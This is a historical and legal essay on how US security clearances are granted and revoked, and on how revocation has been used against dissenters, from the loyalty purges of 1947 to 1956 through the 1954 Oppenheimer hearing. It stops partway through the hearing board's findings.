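# Security clearance revocation as a punishment for dissent, from Oppenheimer to frontier AI

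## What a security clearance is and how it is taken away

A security clearance is a government's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information, which officials protect because its release could harm national security. Several million people in the United States hold one, including soldiers, civil servants, employees of private contractors and some former officials who still give advice. Many of them cannot do their jobs without a clearance, so an official who can withdraw it can often end a career.

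American officials have sometimes withdrawn clearances from people whose advice, associations or criticism they disliked. The best-known case is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and lost his clearance in 1954 after opposing a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Trump began revoking the clearances of prominent critics in 2018 and did so on a larger scale from 2025. Officials would have the same power over AI researchers if the government required those researchers to hold clearances. It is usually hard to establish whether a particular revocation was a punishment, because the ordinary process gives officials wide discretion and requires little proof.

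### Levels, need-to-know and employment

The three levels of clearance correspond to the harm that a leak could do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), disclosing Confidential information would damage national security, disclosing Secret information would cause serious damage, and disclosing Top Secret information would cause "exceptionally grave damage". Two further categories, mostly at the Top Secret level, carry extra restrictions: sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs, which are highly sensitive projects.

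The Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons design, has its own names for clearances. Its Q clearance corresponds roughly to Top Secret and its L clearance to Secret. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, groups them this way in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). The department's access rules cover special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) as well as documents, so a technician who never reads classified documents may still need a clearance to handle the material.

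To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. These requirements are in *Executive Order 12968*, which President Clinton signed in 1995 and which still governs the system in amended form. Whoever holds the information decides whether a colleague has a need-to-know, meaning that the colleague's work requires it.

GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) distinguishes eligibility for access to classified information from suitability for a government job, and both from permission to enter buildings and use computer systems. A person can be found suitable for a government job but ineligible for classified access, though in practice they can't hold a job that consists of classified work.

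An agency can end someone's access to classified information in two ways. It can revoke the clearance, which is a judgment about the person and gives them a right to reply. It can also decide that the person's work no longer requires access. Executive Order 12968 makes this second decision "conclusive", with no explanation or appeal, so an official may be able to remove a critic from a project without revoking their clearance.

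### How many people hold one

The latest public, official count of people eligible for a clearance across the whole government is in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022), an article on ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, the report counted 4.2 million eligible people, 1.3 million of them at Top Secret.

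The nearest recent official figure for the number of clearance holders is in *Personnel Vetting* (2025), from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that runs most background checks. It gives about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025, probably including some people in positions of public trust who hold no clearance. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting, charts the Defense Department's cleared population, leaving out four intelligence agencies. ClearanceJobs reads an earlier edition of that chart as showing roughly 5.5 million eligible people by early fiscal 2026, of whom only 2.2 to 2.4 million are in posts that use the access. The chart's total is high partly because it includes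 people who have left their posts but remain eligible.

I would not rely on the second digit of any of these numbers. When GAO checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population at seven agencies, it found 14 inaccurate and another 10 incomplete. The data support little more than rough totals of over four million people eligible and over two million using that eligibility.

### From application to decision

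A person can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency sponsors the application because their work for the government requires access to classified information. The applicant completes a long questionnaire and consents to searches of financial records, consumer reports and foreign travel records. Under Executive Order 12968, that consent lasts as long as the person has access and for three years afterwards, but investigators can use it only on specified grounds.

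DCSA then carries out the investigation, as it does in about 95% of cases across the government. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, its initial investigations took an average of 82 days for the highest tier, which includes Top Secret, and 57 days for the tier below, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

An official called an adjudicator decides the case. The criteria are in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as Directive 4. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, a presidential appointee.) There are thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M:

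- A to C: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference
- D to F: sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances
- G to J: alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct
- K to M: handling of protected information, outside activities, use of information technology

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can mitigate it. Unpaid debts count against an applicant, for example, but less so if a medical emergency caused them and the person is paying them off. The adjudicator is supposed to weigh the whole person, including favorable evidence, although concerns under a single guideline can be enough to deny or revoke a clearance. The adjudicator can also recommend approval with a warning, or with conditions that manage a particular risk.

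Approval used to hold until the next periodic reinvestigation, years later. DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Continuous vetting has replaced them. Automated checks of public and government records run constantly and send alerts to security staff, so a case can reopen at any time. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA's inventory of alerts needing further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. The 1995 order also encourages cleared employees to report doubts about one another.

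### Suspension, revocation and appeal

When an agency receives damaging information about a clearance holder, the adjudicator considers whether to suspend the clearance until a final decision. The review procedures in Executive Order 12968 apply only to denials and revocations, after an agency has found that a person fails to meet the standards. The order gives someone under suspension no right to an explanation or a hearing, and it sets no deadline for ending the suspension.

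Revocation is slower and involves more steps. The agency gives the person a written explanation, commonly called a statement of reasons, in as much detail as secrecy permits. The person can ask for the documents behind it, hire a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing, and at some stage appear in person before an official other than the investigators. If the agency still decides to revoke the clearance, the person can appeal in writing to a panel of at least three people. The agency head appoints the panel and must choose two of its members from outside the security field.

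These steps offer reasonable protection against an honest mistake, but much less against a hostile agency head, who can decide the appeal personally. The head or principal deputy can also withhold any of the steps by certifying that it would reveal classified information. The head can bypass the whole procedure after determining that it cannot be used consistently with national security. The order makes each of those determinations conclusive and creates no right that a person could enforce in court.

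Contractors' employees have stronger hearing rights than government employees. These rights come from Executive Order 10865, which President Eisenhower signed in 1960 after the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer in *Greene v. McElroy*. The 1995 order leaves them intact, and the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) puts them into practice. A contractor's employee can have a hearing before an administrative judge and can cross-examine people who gave adverse statements, with exceptions for confidential informants and witnesses too ill to testify. A government lawyer has to prove the facts in dispute. The 1995 order does not guarantee government employees cross-examination or a judge, though agencies may offer more than it requires.

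Contractor staff get a better hearing than civil servants, but their weaker job protection partly offsets this advantage. Civil servants generally have legal protection against dismissal, while most contractor staff work for private companies that can dismiss them at will. Cleared staff at an AI company would ordinarily be in the contractor group.

### Why doubt favors the government

Congress set the basic test in 1994. The U.S. Code's *Procedures* (1996) allows access only where it is "clearly consistent" with national security, unless the President permits otherwise. The 1995 order added that officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, and Directive 4 repeats this rule.

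Doubt counts against the individual in a clearance case, whereas reasonable doubt in a criminal court frees the defendant. The government does not have to show that the person has leaked anything or probably will. It needs only facts that raise a concern. The burden then passes to the individual, and even at a contractor's hearing the employee must finally persuade the judge that access is safe. To do so, the employee has to disprove a prediction about their own future conduct, which nobody can fully do. Under the rule, an adjudicator who is fairly confident but still uneasy should refuse access.

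There is a good argument for this rule. If a refusal is wrong, one person loses a job, but a wrong approval can expose agents or weapons designs that no later ruling can make secret again. I think the rule is defensible for honest decisions, but it also makes dishonest ones hard to detect. An official with a grudge and one who is merely cautious can read the same file, cite the same guideline and reach the same result, so the result alone is weak evidence of motive.

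### Where the guidelines could reach opinion

None of the thirteen guidelines names dissent as a concern. Several are loose enough that an official could stretch them to cover it.

Guideline A, on allegiance, covers "association or sympathy" with people or groups that use force or other illegal means to influence the government or to stop officials from doing their duties. This excludes lawful criticism but might include sympathy with a protest group that blocks a laboratory's gate. Guideline B covers contact with foreign friends and professional associates that creates a heightened risk of manipulation or pressure. In many scientific fields, almost everyone has foreign contacts. Guideline L, on outside activities, extends to work for organizations that publish analysis of defense, foreign affairs or protected technology, including many think tanks.

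Guideline E, on personal conduct, is the broadest. It lets an adjudicator combine information that no other guideline covers into a finding of "questionable judgment". Its examples include disruptive behavior, releasing an employer's proprietary information, and breaking a written commitment made to an employer as a condition of employment. An engineer who broke a confidentiality agreement to report a safety problem could fall under this guideline even if they disclosed nothing classified.

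The nondiscrimination clause in both the order and the directive covers race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability and sexual orientation, but not political opinion. Executive Order 12968 also lets agencies consider "any matter that relates to the determination", so the main limit in the text is relevance, which the agency itself judges. Executive Order 10865 says that a decision against a contractor's employee is not a finding of disloyalty, which protects the employee's reputation but does not preserve the clearance. The bars on revoking a clearance to punish dissent are outside the clearance rules, in the First Amendment and in the statutes that forbid retaliation against whistleblowers.

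### What the person loses

People whose jobs require access are usually reassigned or dismissed when their clearance is revoked. The revocation also affects their search for another job, because agencies record their decisions in shared databases. Agencies normally accept one another's clearances, but they can refuse when there is substantial information that the person may not meet the standards. Only an agency can start a new application, so a dismissed employee must find a sponsor willing to take on someone with a revocation on file. A long suspension can do much of the same damage before anyone has decided the case.

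Many former officials keep their eligibility so that the government can go on consulting them, and some earn money from work that depends on it. After the White House threatened to revoke the clearances of several retired officials in 2018, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency described his own case in The Cipher Brief's *A Very Personal Take on Threats to Strip Security Clearances*. He wrote that losing his clearance "would anger but not destroy me", since he did not depend on government business in retirement. He expected the threatened officials to keep talking. He worried more about lower-ranking staff in agencies that require a clearance for employment, because their superiors might conclude that revocation had become an acceptable way to manage them.

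## Loyalty and security risk in the purges of 1947 to 1956

In 1953, President Eisenhower made the "clearly consistent" test, which governs security clearances today, a requirement for every civilian job in the federal government, including hospital cook. His order replaced a loyalty program that President Truman had begun in 1947, and the two programs together screened about five million people. Neither was strictly a clearance system, since employees without access to classified information could also fail. Agencies that handled secrets also ran clearance checks, often using the same kind of evidence.

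### Disloyalty, security risk and unsuitability

Officials of the period distinguished three ideas that the programs later conflated. A disloyal employee gives allegiance to another power or wants to overthrow the government. A security risk may be loyal but is likely to leak secrets or give in to pressure, for example because they drink or talk too much. An unsuitable employee is a bad hire for other reasons, such as a laborer who has a serious arrest record.

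Disloyalty and security risk were also supposed to have different remedies. In 1950 Congress considered a bill to let the heads of sensitive agencies dismiss security risks on their own authority. Some of the testimony appears in the National Security Council's *Security Requirements for Government Employment* (1954), a report by the Civil Service Commission, the agency that oversaw federal employment. Felix Larkin told senators on behalf of the Defense Department that a disloyal person should hold no federal job, but that a loyal person who was a security risk could move to work that involved no secrets. For example, if the department had no such work for a chemical engineer, it would let the engineer go, but another agency should be free to hire them.

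Dan Kimball, the Under Secretary of the Navy, described an employee whose wife came from a family of Communists. Investigators found nothing disloyal about the man and were not sure he was a risk. They offered him a less sensitive post in another part of the country, and he took it. Kimball wanted the power to dismiss him if he had refused.

Loyalty and security risk make sense as separate categories. A man with Communist in-laws could lose his access to secrets and still earn a living. Congress passed Public Law 733, which at first covered eleven agencies.

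### How the test loosened

Truman started the loyalty program in March 1947 with *Executive Order 9835*. An agency could dismiss an employee if the evidence as a whole gave "reasonable grounds" for believing the person disloyal. The order did not define disloyalty and left that to a new Loyalty Review Board inside the Civil Service Commission, which heard appeals from across the government.

In *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*, the legal historian Handler (2026) found from the board's archives that it read the order narrowly at first. The board required a preponderance of the evidence, meaning disloyalty had to be more likely than not. It judged present loyalty, so a person who had left a radical group years before could in principle keep their job. Advocating a different economic system did not count as disloyalty unless the employee also favored unconstitutional means of achieving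 it.

Republicans in Congress thought the existing rule produced too few dismissals. By 1950 the State Department had found none of its employees disloyal. Hiram Bingham, a former senator who took over the board around then, told its members that the government contained a few "very dangerous persons" who could not be dismissed under the rule. At his urging, Truman (1951) changed the test in *Executive Order 10241* to "reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved".

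The new wording made doubt about an employee's loyalty count against them instead of in their favor. A board that thought an employee was 80% likely to be loyal had to keep them under the 1947 test but could dismiss them under the 1951 test. According to Handler's figures, agency boards processed 2,115 cases in 1951 and 5,207 in 1952, while resignations before a decision rose from 217 to 952. On appeal, the Loyalty Review Board ruled against 43% of the people whose cases it decided in 1950, 70% in 1951, 47% in 1952 and 82% in 1953. It decided fewer than 130 cases in each of those years, so the swings may be partly due to chance.

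*Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) dropped loyalty as a separate test. An agency now had to be satisfied that employing someone was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Investigators were to look for spying and subversion, and also for drunkenness, drug addiction, serious mental illness, "sexual perversion", and any behavior or associations suggesting that a person was "not reliable or trustworthy". The order abolished the Loyalty Review Board, so the head of the agency made the final decision.

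Philip Young, chairman of the Civil Service Commission, defended the change before the Senate in 1954. He argued that removal under the old program branded a person as disloyal, so officials hesitated to act without proof of a clearly disloyal act, while a finding of security risk carried no such accusation. He had a point, and a program that quietly moved loyal but indiscreet people away from secrets might have been kinder than Truman's. But Eisenhower applied the standard even to jobs that gave no access to secrets. The commission had to ask the Attorney General whether a kitchen helper in a veterans' hospital or an animal attendant at the National Zoo could be a security risk under the order.

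A food and drug inspector lost his job this way after his department accused him of associating with alleged Communists. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1956 in *Cole v. Young* (opinion on Justia).

### Lists, informants and repeat hearings

A loyalty case usually began with a name check. Agencies sent the names of their staff to the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which checked them against its files. Investigators of new applicants also consulted police records, former employers, schools and the files of the House Un-American Activities Committee, a congressional body that searched for Communists. If anything derogatory turned up, agents interviewed people who knew the employee. The agency could then bring charges before a loyalty board of at least three of its own staff.

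Many charges rested on the Attorney General's list of subversive organizations, which the Justice Department published in December 1947, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Guilt by Association*. The organizations had no hearing before they went on the list, and the Loyalty Review Board forbade agency boards to reconsider whether an organization belonged on it. Membership was supposed to be only one piece of evidence, but someone who had joined a left-wing group at college in the 1930s might have to explain it to a panel of colleagues fifteen years later. Eleanor Bontecou, a lawyer who represented accused employees and wrote an early history of the program, thought that in some prominent cases past membership created a presumption almost impossible to overcome.

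The employee could bring a lawyer and call witnesses, but often could not question the accuser. The 1947 order let the FBI withhold the names of confidential informants even from the employing agency, as long as it gave the agency enough information to weigh what they had said. Boards could ask FBI agents how reliable a source was. Handler credits the Loyalty Review Board for this and for telling agencies to discount witnesses who failed to appear. Still, an employee who did not know an informant's identity could hardly show that the informant had a grudge.

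Employees who had been cleared could be judged again. The Loyalty Review Board audited decisions in favor of employees and sometimes overturned them. It overturned the clearance of John Peters, a Yale professor of medicine with a government appointment, after his agency's board had cleared him twice. Officials also had another reason to reopen old files each time the test changed, and the 1953 order required agencies to rejudge past cases that had not met a comparable standard. In December 1953 agencies reported about 9,000 cases still waiting for review. They later cut that figure to about 5,000, partly because some of the employees had already left.

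Employees could also wait months for a first hearing. In March 1954 the Civil Service Commission received a letter about an employee who had been suspended without pay since the previous August and had still not had a hearing.

### How many people lost their jobs

Young gave the Senate the final results of Truman's program in March 1954. Loyalty boards had received 26,236 cases:

- 18,279 ended in clearance or were still undecided when the program closed
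- 6,828 stopped because the person resigned or withdrew an application
- 560 ended in removal or refusal of a job on loyalty grounds
- 569 went to the Army to handle under security laws

These totals include applicants as well as employees. Handler's narrower table of agency cases shows 210 unfavorable decisions out of about 13,000. *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, gave an earlier count of 308 dismissals and 3,103 resignations by the time the test changed. All three suggest that far more people left during an investigation than lost their jobs at the end of one.

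Historians most often quote a much higher figure. Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* gives an estimate of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations among more than five million people screened. The estimate covers 1947 to 1956, so it includes Eisenhower's security cases. In The Foreign Service Journal (2020), Harry Kopp reports the historian Landon Storrs's estimate of 2,700 federal civilians dismissed over the same period, along with 750 military personnel and 5,400 contract workers, mostly in port security. In an unpublished 1964 study, Rutgers professor Paul Tillett put the number of people investigated at 6.5 million. Nobody can settle these differences now because the government has destroyed most of the files.

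The Eisenhower figures caused a political fight. In the autumn of 1953 the White House announced that 1,456 employees had left for security reasons in the program's first four months. Time magazine noted that the announcement did not separate subversion from habitual drunkenness. By January the total had passed 2,200. Time reported that Republicans including Thomas Dewey, the governor of New York, and Herbert Brownell, the Attorney General, used the total as evidence of subversion under Truman.

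The Civil Service Commission's own breakdown did not support them. By the end of 1953 it had counted 2,486 departures (1,086 dismissals and 1,400 resignations). Fewer than one in five of the files held information about subversive activities or associations. (The commission gave 492 such files in its summary and 429 in its table.) Criminal convictions appeared in 636 files. Only 33 of the people dismissed had had a hearing.

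The resignations are the weakest part of the count. Agencies included anyone who resigned with damaging information on file, even if the agency had not brought charges. About 172,000 people resigned from the government in the same seven months, for all sorts of reasons, so some of the 1,400 may never have known about the information in their files.

The official claims about the number of security risks kept growing. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program* describes a later official count of 8,008 security risks, of whom 5,912 had left for reasons unrelated to loyalty. The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956), an article published in a student newspaper a month before a presidential election, put the administration's highest claim at 9,600. It contrasted this with a congressional finding that agencies had removed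 342 people as security risks. Both numbers could be accurate if Congress counted only formal removals on security grounds and the administration counted everyone who left with something in their file. The larger number is a poor measure of how many dangerous people the government had employed.

### The China specialists

John Service and John Paton Davies were American diplomats in China during the Second World War. Both reported that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government was corrupt and losing support, and that Mao Zedong's Communists would probably be the stronger side after the war. They wanted Washington to keep open the possibility of working with Mao, but Patrick Hurley, the ambassador, wanted full support for Chiang. When Hurley resigned in 1945, he accused career diplomats of siding with the Communists. After the Communists won the civil war in 1949, people in Congress who were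 asking who had "lost" China could point to the diplomats Hurley had accused.

In 1945 Service gave his critics grounds to attack him by passing copies of official reports to the editor of *Amerasia*, a magazine about Asia. A grand jury refused to indict him, and the State Department's loyalty board cleared him repeatedly. The Loyalty Review Board then audited the case under the 1951 test and found reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and the department dismissed him in December 1951. He got his job back after the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the department had broken its own procedures.

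Service had disclosed documents, so an official could honestly have thought him careless with secrets, and his dismissal was not simply a penalty for dissent. But the department had known about the *Amerasia* episode each time it cleared him. By 1951 the test had changed, and keeping him had become more politically damaging.

The Davies case is much better evidence that officials were punishing advice. Davies had also come through several investigations before a new security board took up his case under Eisenhower's order. In November 1954 John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, dismissed him for lacking "judgment, discretion and reliability". The published findings faulted his policy recommendations, his attitude toward existing policy and how he had voiced his disagreements outside official channels, but nobody found him disloyal. Davies moved to Peru, where he made furniture, and did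 not receive a clearance again until 1969.

The department would have struggled to dismiss Davies under the 1947 test, which required a finding of disloyalty. The 1953 test let it treat a disagreement about China as a defect of judgment, and therefore as a security risk. An adjudicator today could reason the same way under the guideline on personal conduct, which also depends on "questionable judgment".

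### Condon and Qian

The physicist Edward Condon directed the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. He had left Los Alamos in 1943 after a few weeks because he objected to its security rules, and after the war he helped senators who were trying to put atomic energy under civilian control. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared him days earlier, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that summer.

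Condon left for private industry in 1951, but his new employer, Corning Glass, did work for the Navy that required a clearance. A security board granted him one in July 1954. When newspapers reported this in October, the Secretary of the Navy suspended the clearance within days. Condon then withdrew his application, unwilling to go through another round of reviews. No board had made a final finding that he was disloyal or a security risk, but the rules set no limit on reviews, so his opponents could keep asking for them until he gave up. His politics and his open dislike of secrecy probably explain much of their persistence, although a cautious official might also have wanted to examine his contacts with foreign scientists and diplomats.

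Qian Xuesen (then spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in America) was a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and a founder of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He had advised the American military during the war and gone to Germany in 1945 to question its rocket engineers. The FBI came to believe he had joined a Communist group in Pasadena in the late 1930s, which he denied. The Army withdrew his clearance in June 1950.

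Qian could no longer do much of his work and decided to go back to China. Immigration officials detained him, and the government then ordered his deportation but would not let him leave, because of what he knew. He spent five years under restrictions in California. In 1955 the United States let him go, around the time China released American airmen captured in the Korean War.

Qian went on to lead China's missile program. China tested a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, the Navy official who had asked Congress for the power to dismiss loyal employees as security risks, had tried to keep Qian in the United States and later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

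The size of the loss is uncertain. The Soviet Union supplied China with missiles and engineers in the late 1950s, so China would probably have built its own rockets eventually without Qian. But the United States gave a hostile government one of its best rocket scientists, who could organize an entire industry. The stated reason was to protect secrets, many of which were five years out of date by the time he left. Qian was not known as a critic of American policy, so his case is an example of the harm a mistaken revocation can do, but it is little evidence about the punishment of dissent.

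### Gay employees

The dismissals of gay men and lesbians had nothing to do with dissent either. Agencies were forcing out gay employees well before Eisenhower's order. In February 1950 a State Department official told the Senate that 91 employees, most of them homosexual, had left the department as security risks. The 1953 order made "sexual perversion" a ground for investigation across the government. Of the 2,486 departures that the Civil Service Commission counted that year, 207 involved files containing such information, and 49 of those were at the State Department. Macmillan's *Red Scare*, a history textbook, puts dismissals over the decade at more than a thousand. People who resigned quietly to avoid exposure are difficult to count.

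Officials justified dismissing gay employees by citing the risk of blackmail. A foreign agent who discovered that an employee was gay could threaten to reveal it unless the employee handed over secrets. This was a coherent worry in a society that treated homosexuality as a crime. But a Senate inquiry in 1950 could not identify an American who had betrayed secrets under this kind of blackmail, and relied on the story of an Austrian intelligence officer from before the First World War. The policy also increased the danger, because employees who would lose their jobs if exposed had a much stronger reason to give in to a blackmailer.

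These dismissals show that not every security purge was a campaign against critics. Dulles used a loose standard to remove Davies for bad judgment, and other officials used the same standard to act on prejudice. In both cases, the paperwork described the employee as a security risk.

### Soviet espionage and what the boards found

Soviet spies had worked inside the American government, and the case for screening rests on that fact. Storrs (2015), who is otherwise critical of the purges, states in *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare* that more than three hundred American Communists passed information to the Soviet Union, mostly during the Second World War. They included government employees and technicians on the atomic bomb project. Historians still disagree about how much damage they did.

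The most damaging atomic spy was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team and gave Moscow details of the plutonium bomb. The Week's *Removing 'the enemy within'* says that he and other spies on the project helped the Soviet Union build the weapon it tested in 1949. American codebreakers working on a project later known as Venona found evidence against Fuchs in Soviet intelligence telegrams, and he confessed in January 1950.

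Venona considerably strengthens the defense of the loyalty program. Many of the agents in the decrypted Soviet telegrams had come to espionage through the Communist Party or its circles, so investigators had reason to ask about membership. The government also had good evidence it could not disclose, because revealing the decryptions at a hearing would have shown Moscow which messages the Americans could read. It did not release them until 1995. An unnamed source cited against an employee might have been a malicious neighbor or a decrypted Soviet telegram, and the loyalty board itself often couldn't tell which.

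Truman's defenders can add that the program cleared most of the people it investigated. In his *Statement by the President on the Government's Employee Loyalty Program*, which Teaching American History reprints, Truman promised that the program would not become a "witch hunt". Handler argues that the early Loyalty Review Board largely tried to keep that promise, and that its procedures saved many jobs.

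The boards do not seem to have found any spies, however. Kopp concludes that the investigations "caught not a single spy". Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board until Bingham replaced him, told senators in 1950 that the program had not turned up one case of espionage. Bunk's *What Happened the Last Time a President Purged the Bureaucracy* reports that none of the people who lost their jobs in the first four months under Eisenhower's order turned out to be involved in espionage.

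The boards also cleared at least one man who probably had passed secrets. Elizabeth Bentley, a former courier for Soviet intelligence, accused William Remington, a government economist, of giving her confidential information. The Loyalty Review Board cleared him in 1949, but in 1953 a jury convicted him of perjury for denying that he had given her the information. The boards never had authority over Fuchs, because he worked for the British and had left Los Alamos before the program began.

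Unsurprisingly, the boards did badly at this. Not all of the three hundred Americans Storrs describes were among the five million people screened, but even if they had been, there would have been only about one for every 17,000 employees. Soviet handlers told their agents to stay away from open party activity, so a serious spy was less likely to appear on a membership list than someone who had once gone to meetings out of sympathy for the Spanish Republic.

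Counting captured spies can understate the effect of screening, which is also meant to keep spies out. Some of the 6,828 people who resigned or withdrew may have been agents, and the prospect of an FBI check may have discouraged others from applying. There is no good estimate of how many. By the time Truman signed his order, though, Moscow had suspended much of its American spying because Bentley and Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Canada, had changed sides in the autumn of 1945.

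## The 1954 Oppenheimer hearing: security judgment or punishment for advice

By the end of 1953, the security test that applied to hospital cooks also applied to J. Robert Oppenheimer, probably the government's most influential scientific adviser. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons program, suspended his clearance that December. It made the revocation final on June 29, 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. A month earlier, the Commission's hearing board had found him loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets.

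Historians still disagree about whether officials were protecting secrets or getting rid of an adviser. They have plenty of material because the Commission printed the hearing transcript and its members' opinions within weeks. The Energy Department later released the passages the Commission had cut, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*.

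### The advice of 1949

From 1947 to 1952 Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers who advised the Commission. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The physicist Edward Teller had worked on the idea for years without finding a design that clearly worked.

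The committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against a crash program. They doubted the design and thought the work would take resources from ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected morally to a weapon that would mainly kill civilians. Strauss and Teller lobbied against the report, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Oppenheimer dropped his technical objections after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb the following year.

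Oppenheimer made enemies over other issues too. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history that shares its title with the official transcript, describes several of these disputes. He contributed to a 1951 study that favored small nuclear weapons for defending Western Europe over complete reliance on hydrogen bombs, and to a 1952 study that called for stronger air defenses at home. The Air Force disliked both because its budget and prestige depended on long-range bombers. He argued publicly that the government should tell Americans more about the arms race. He had also humiliated Strauss at a congressional hearing in 1949 by dismissing his worries about exporting radioactive isotopes.

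### Borden's letter and the charges

In November 1953, William Borden, who had until recently run the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the director of the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent (Borden, 1953, *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*). Borden had no direct evidence of spying. Part of his case was based on Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before 1943 and Oppenheimer's false statements about that period, and much of the rest was based on his policy advice. Oppenheimer had argued against the hydrogen bomb, against producing more material for atomic bombs, and against nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft. Borden concluded that Oppenheimer had probably given this advice under Soviet direction.

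This inference was weak because a loyal physicist who thought the programs wasteful or wrong might have given the same advice as a Soviet agent, and seven other people had joined Oppenheimer in opposing the crash program. Borden also had strong views. According to the National Park Service, his ideal weapon was a nuclear-powered airplane carrying hydrogen bombs.

Officials who knew the file were mostly unimpressed by Borden's letter. One of the Commission's security officers called it "a rehash of old stuff". The FBI thought Borden had distorted some facts, although it considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. *Notes for Chapter Sixteen*, from Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, cites an assessment for Borden's old committee that disputed many of his points.

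On December 3 President Eisenhower nevertheless ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. Strauss, by then chairman of the Commission, had told Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program. On December 21 Strauss and Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, showed Oppenheimer a draft of the charges. They discussed whether he might resign and gave him about a day to decide. He refused, because resigning would have meant accepting that he was unfit to serve.

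The Atomic Energy Commission's *Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer* (1953) went out two days later over Nichols's signature. Most of it concerned Oppenheimer's donations, friendships and meetings in the late 1930s and early 1940s. The last charge concerned the hydrogen bomb. It faulted him for opposing the weapon on moral grounds, calling it infeasible and politically undesirable, and claiming that the country lacked the staff and facilities to build it. The letter also alleged that he had kept opposing the project after Truman's decision and declined to cooperate fully. It accused him of sending the committee's reports to senior people at Los Alamos to turn them against the project, and of persuading other scientists not to join.

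An honest security officer could have worried about the allegations of obstruction, since a government can expect its advisers not to sabotage a policy once the president has adopted it. Oppenheimer's opinions gave no such reason for concern, because the Commission had asked for them.

### The Gray board

Gordon Gray, the president of the University of North Carolina, chaired the hearing board. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemist. Time pointed out that the two Democrats voted against Oppenheimer and the one Republican voted for him.

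The board heard forty witnesses between April 12 and May 6. Most of the prominent scientists defended Oppenheimer. Teller did not question his loyalty, but said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". General Leslie Groves, who had put Oppenheimer in charge of Los Alamos despite his record, said he would not clear him in 1954. Borden repeated his accusation, but Gray said the board had no evidence that Oppenheimer had spied, as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports.

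Gray and Morgan recommended against restoring the clearance. They found no evidence of disloyalty, and Time quotes their praise for his "unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets". They based the recommendation on four findings:

- His conduct and associations showed serious disregard for the security system.
- He was susceptible to influence.
- His conduct in the hydrogen bomb program was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future participation.
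- He had been less than candid with the board.

The first finding depended heavily on Oppenheimer's dealings with Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French and a close friend. In late 1942 or early 1943, Chevalier told Oppenheimer that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he did not report the approach for about eight months. When he did, he told Colonel Boris Pash, an Army security officer, a false story involving three approaches and would not name Chevalier. He gave the name in December 1943, when Groves ordered him to. He admitted in 1946 that the story was false, and at the hearing he called it a "cock-and-bull story".

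According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, the board was willing to excuse Oppenheimer's Communist connections before the war. It objected to his continuing friendship with Chevalier, whom he had visited in Paris in December 1953, and to what it called "an arrogance of his own judgment" about whom to trust. Its weaker finding, on influence, concerned pressure from the physicist Edward Condon, whose own clearance was under dispute in the same years, and two occasions when Oppenheimer had spoken up for former students after colleagues protested.

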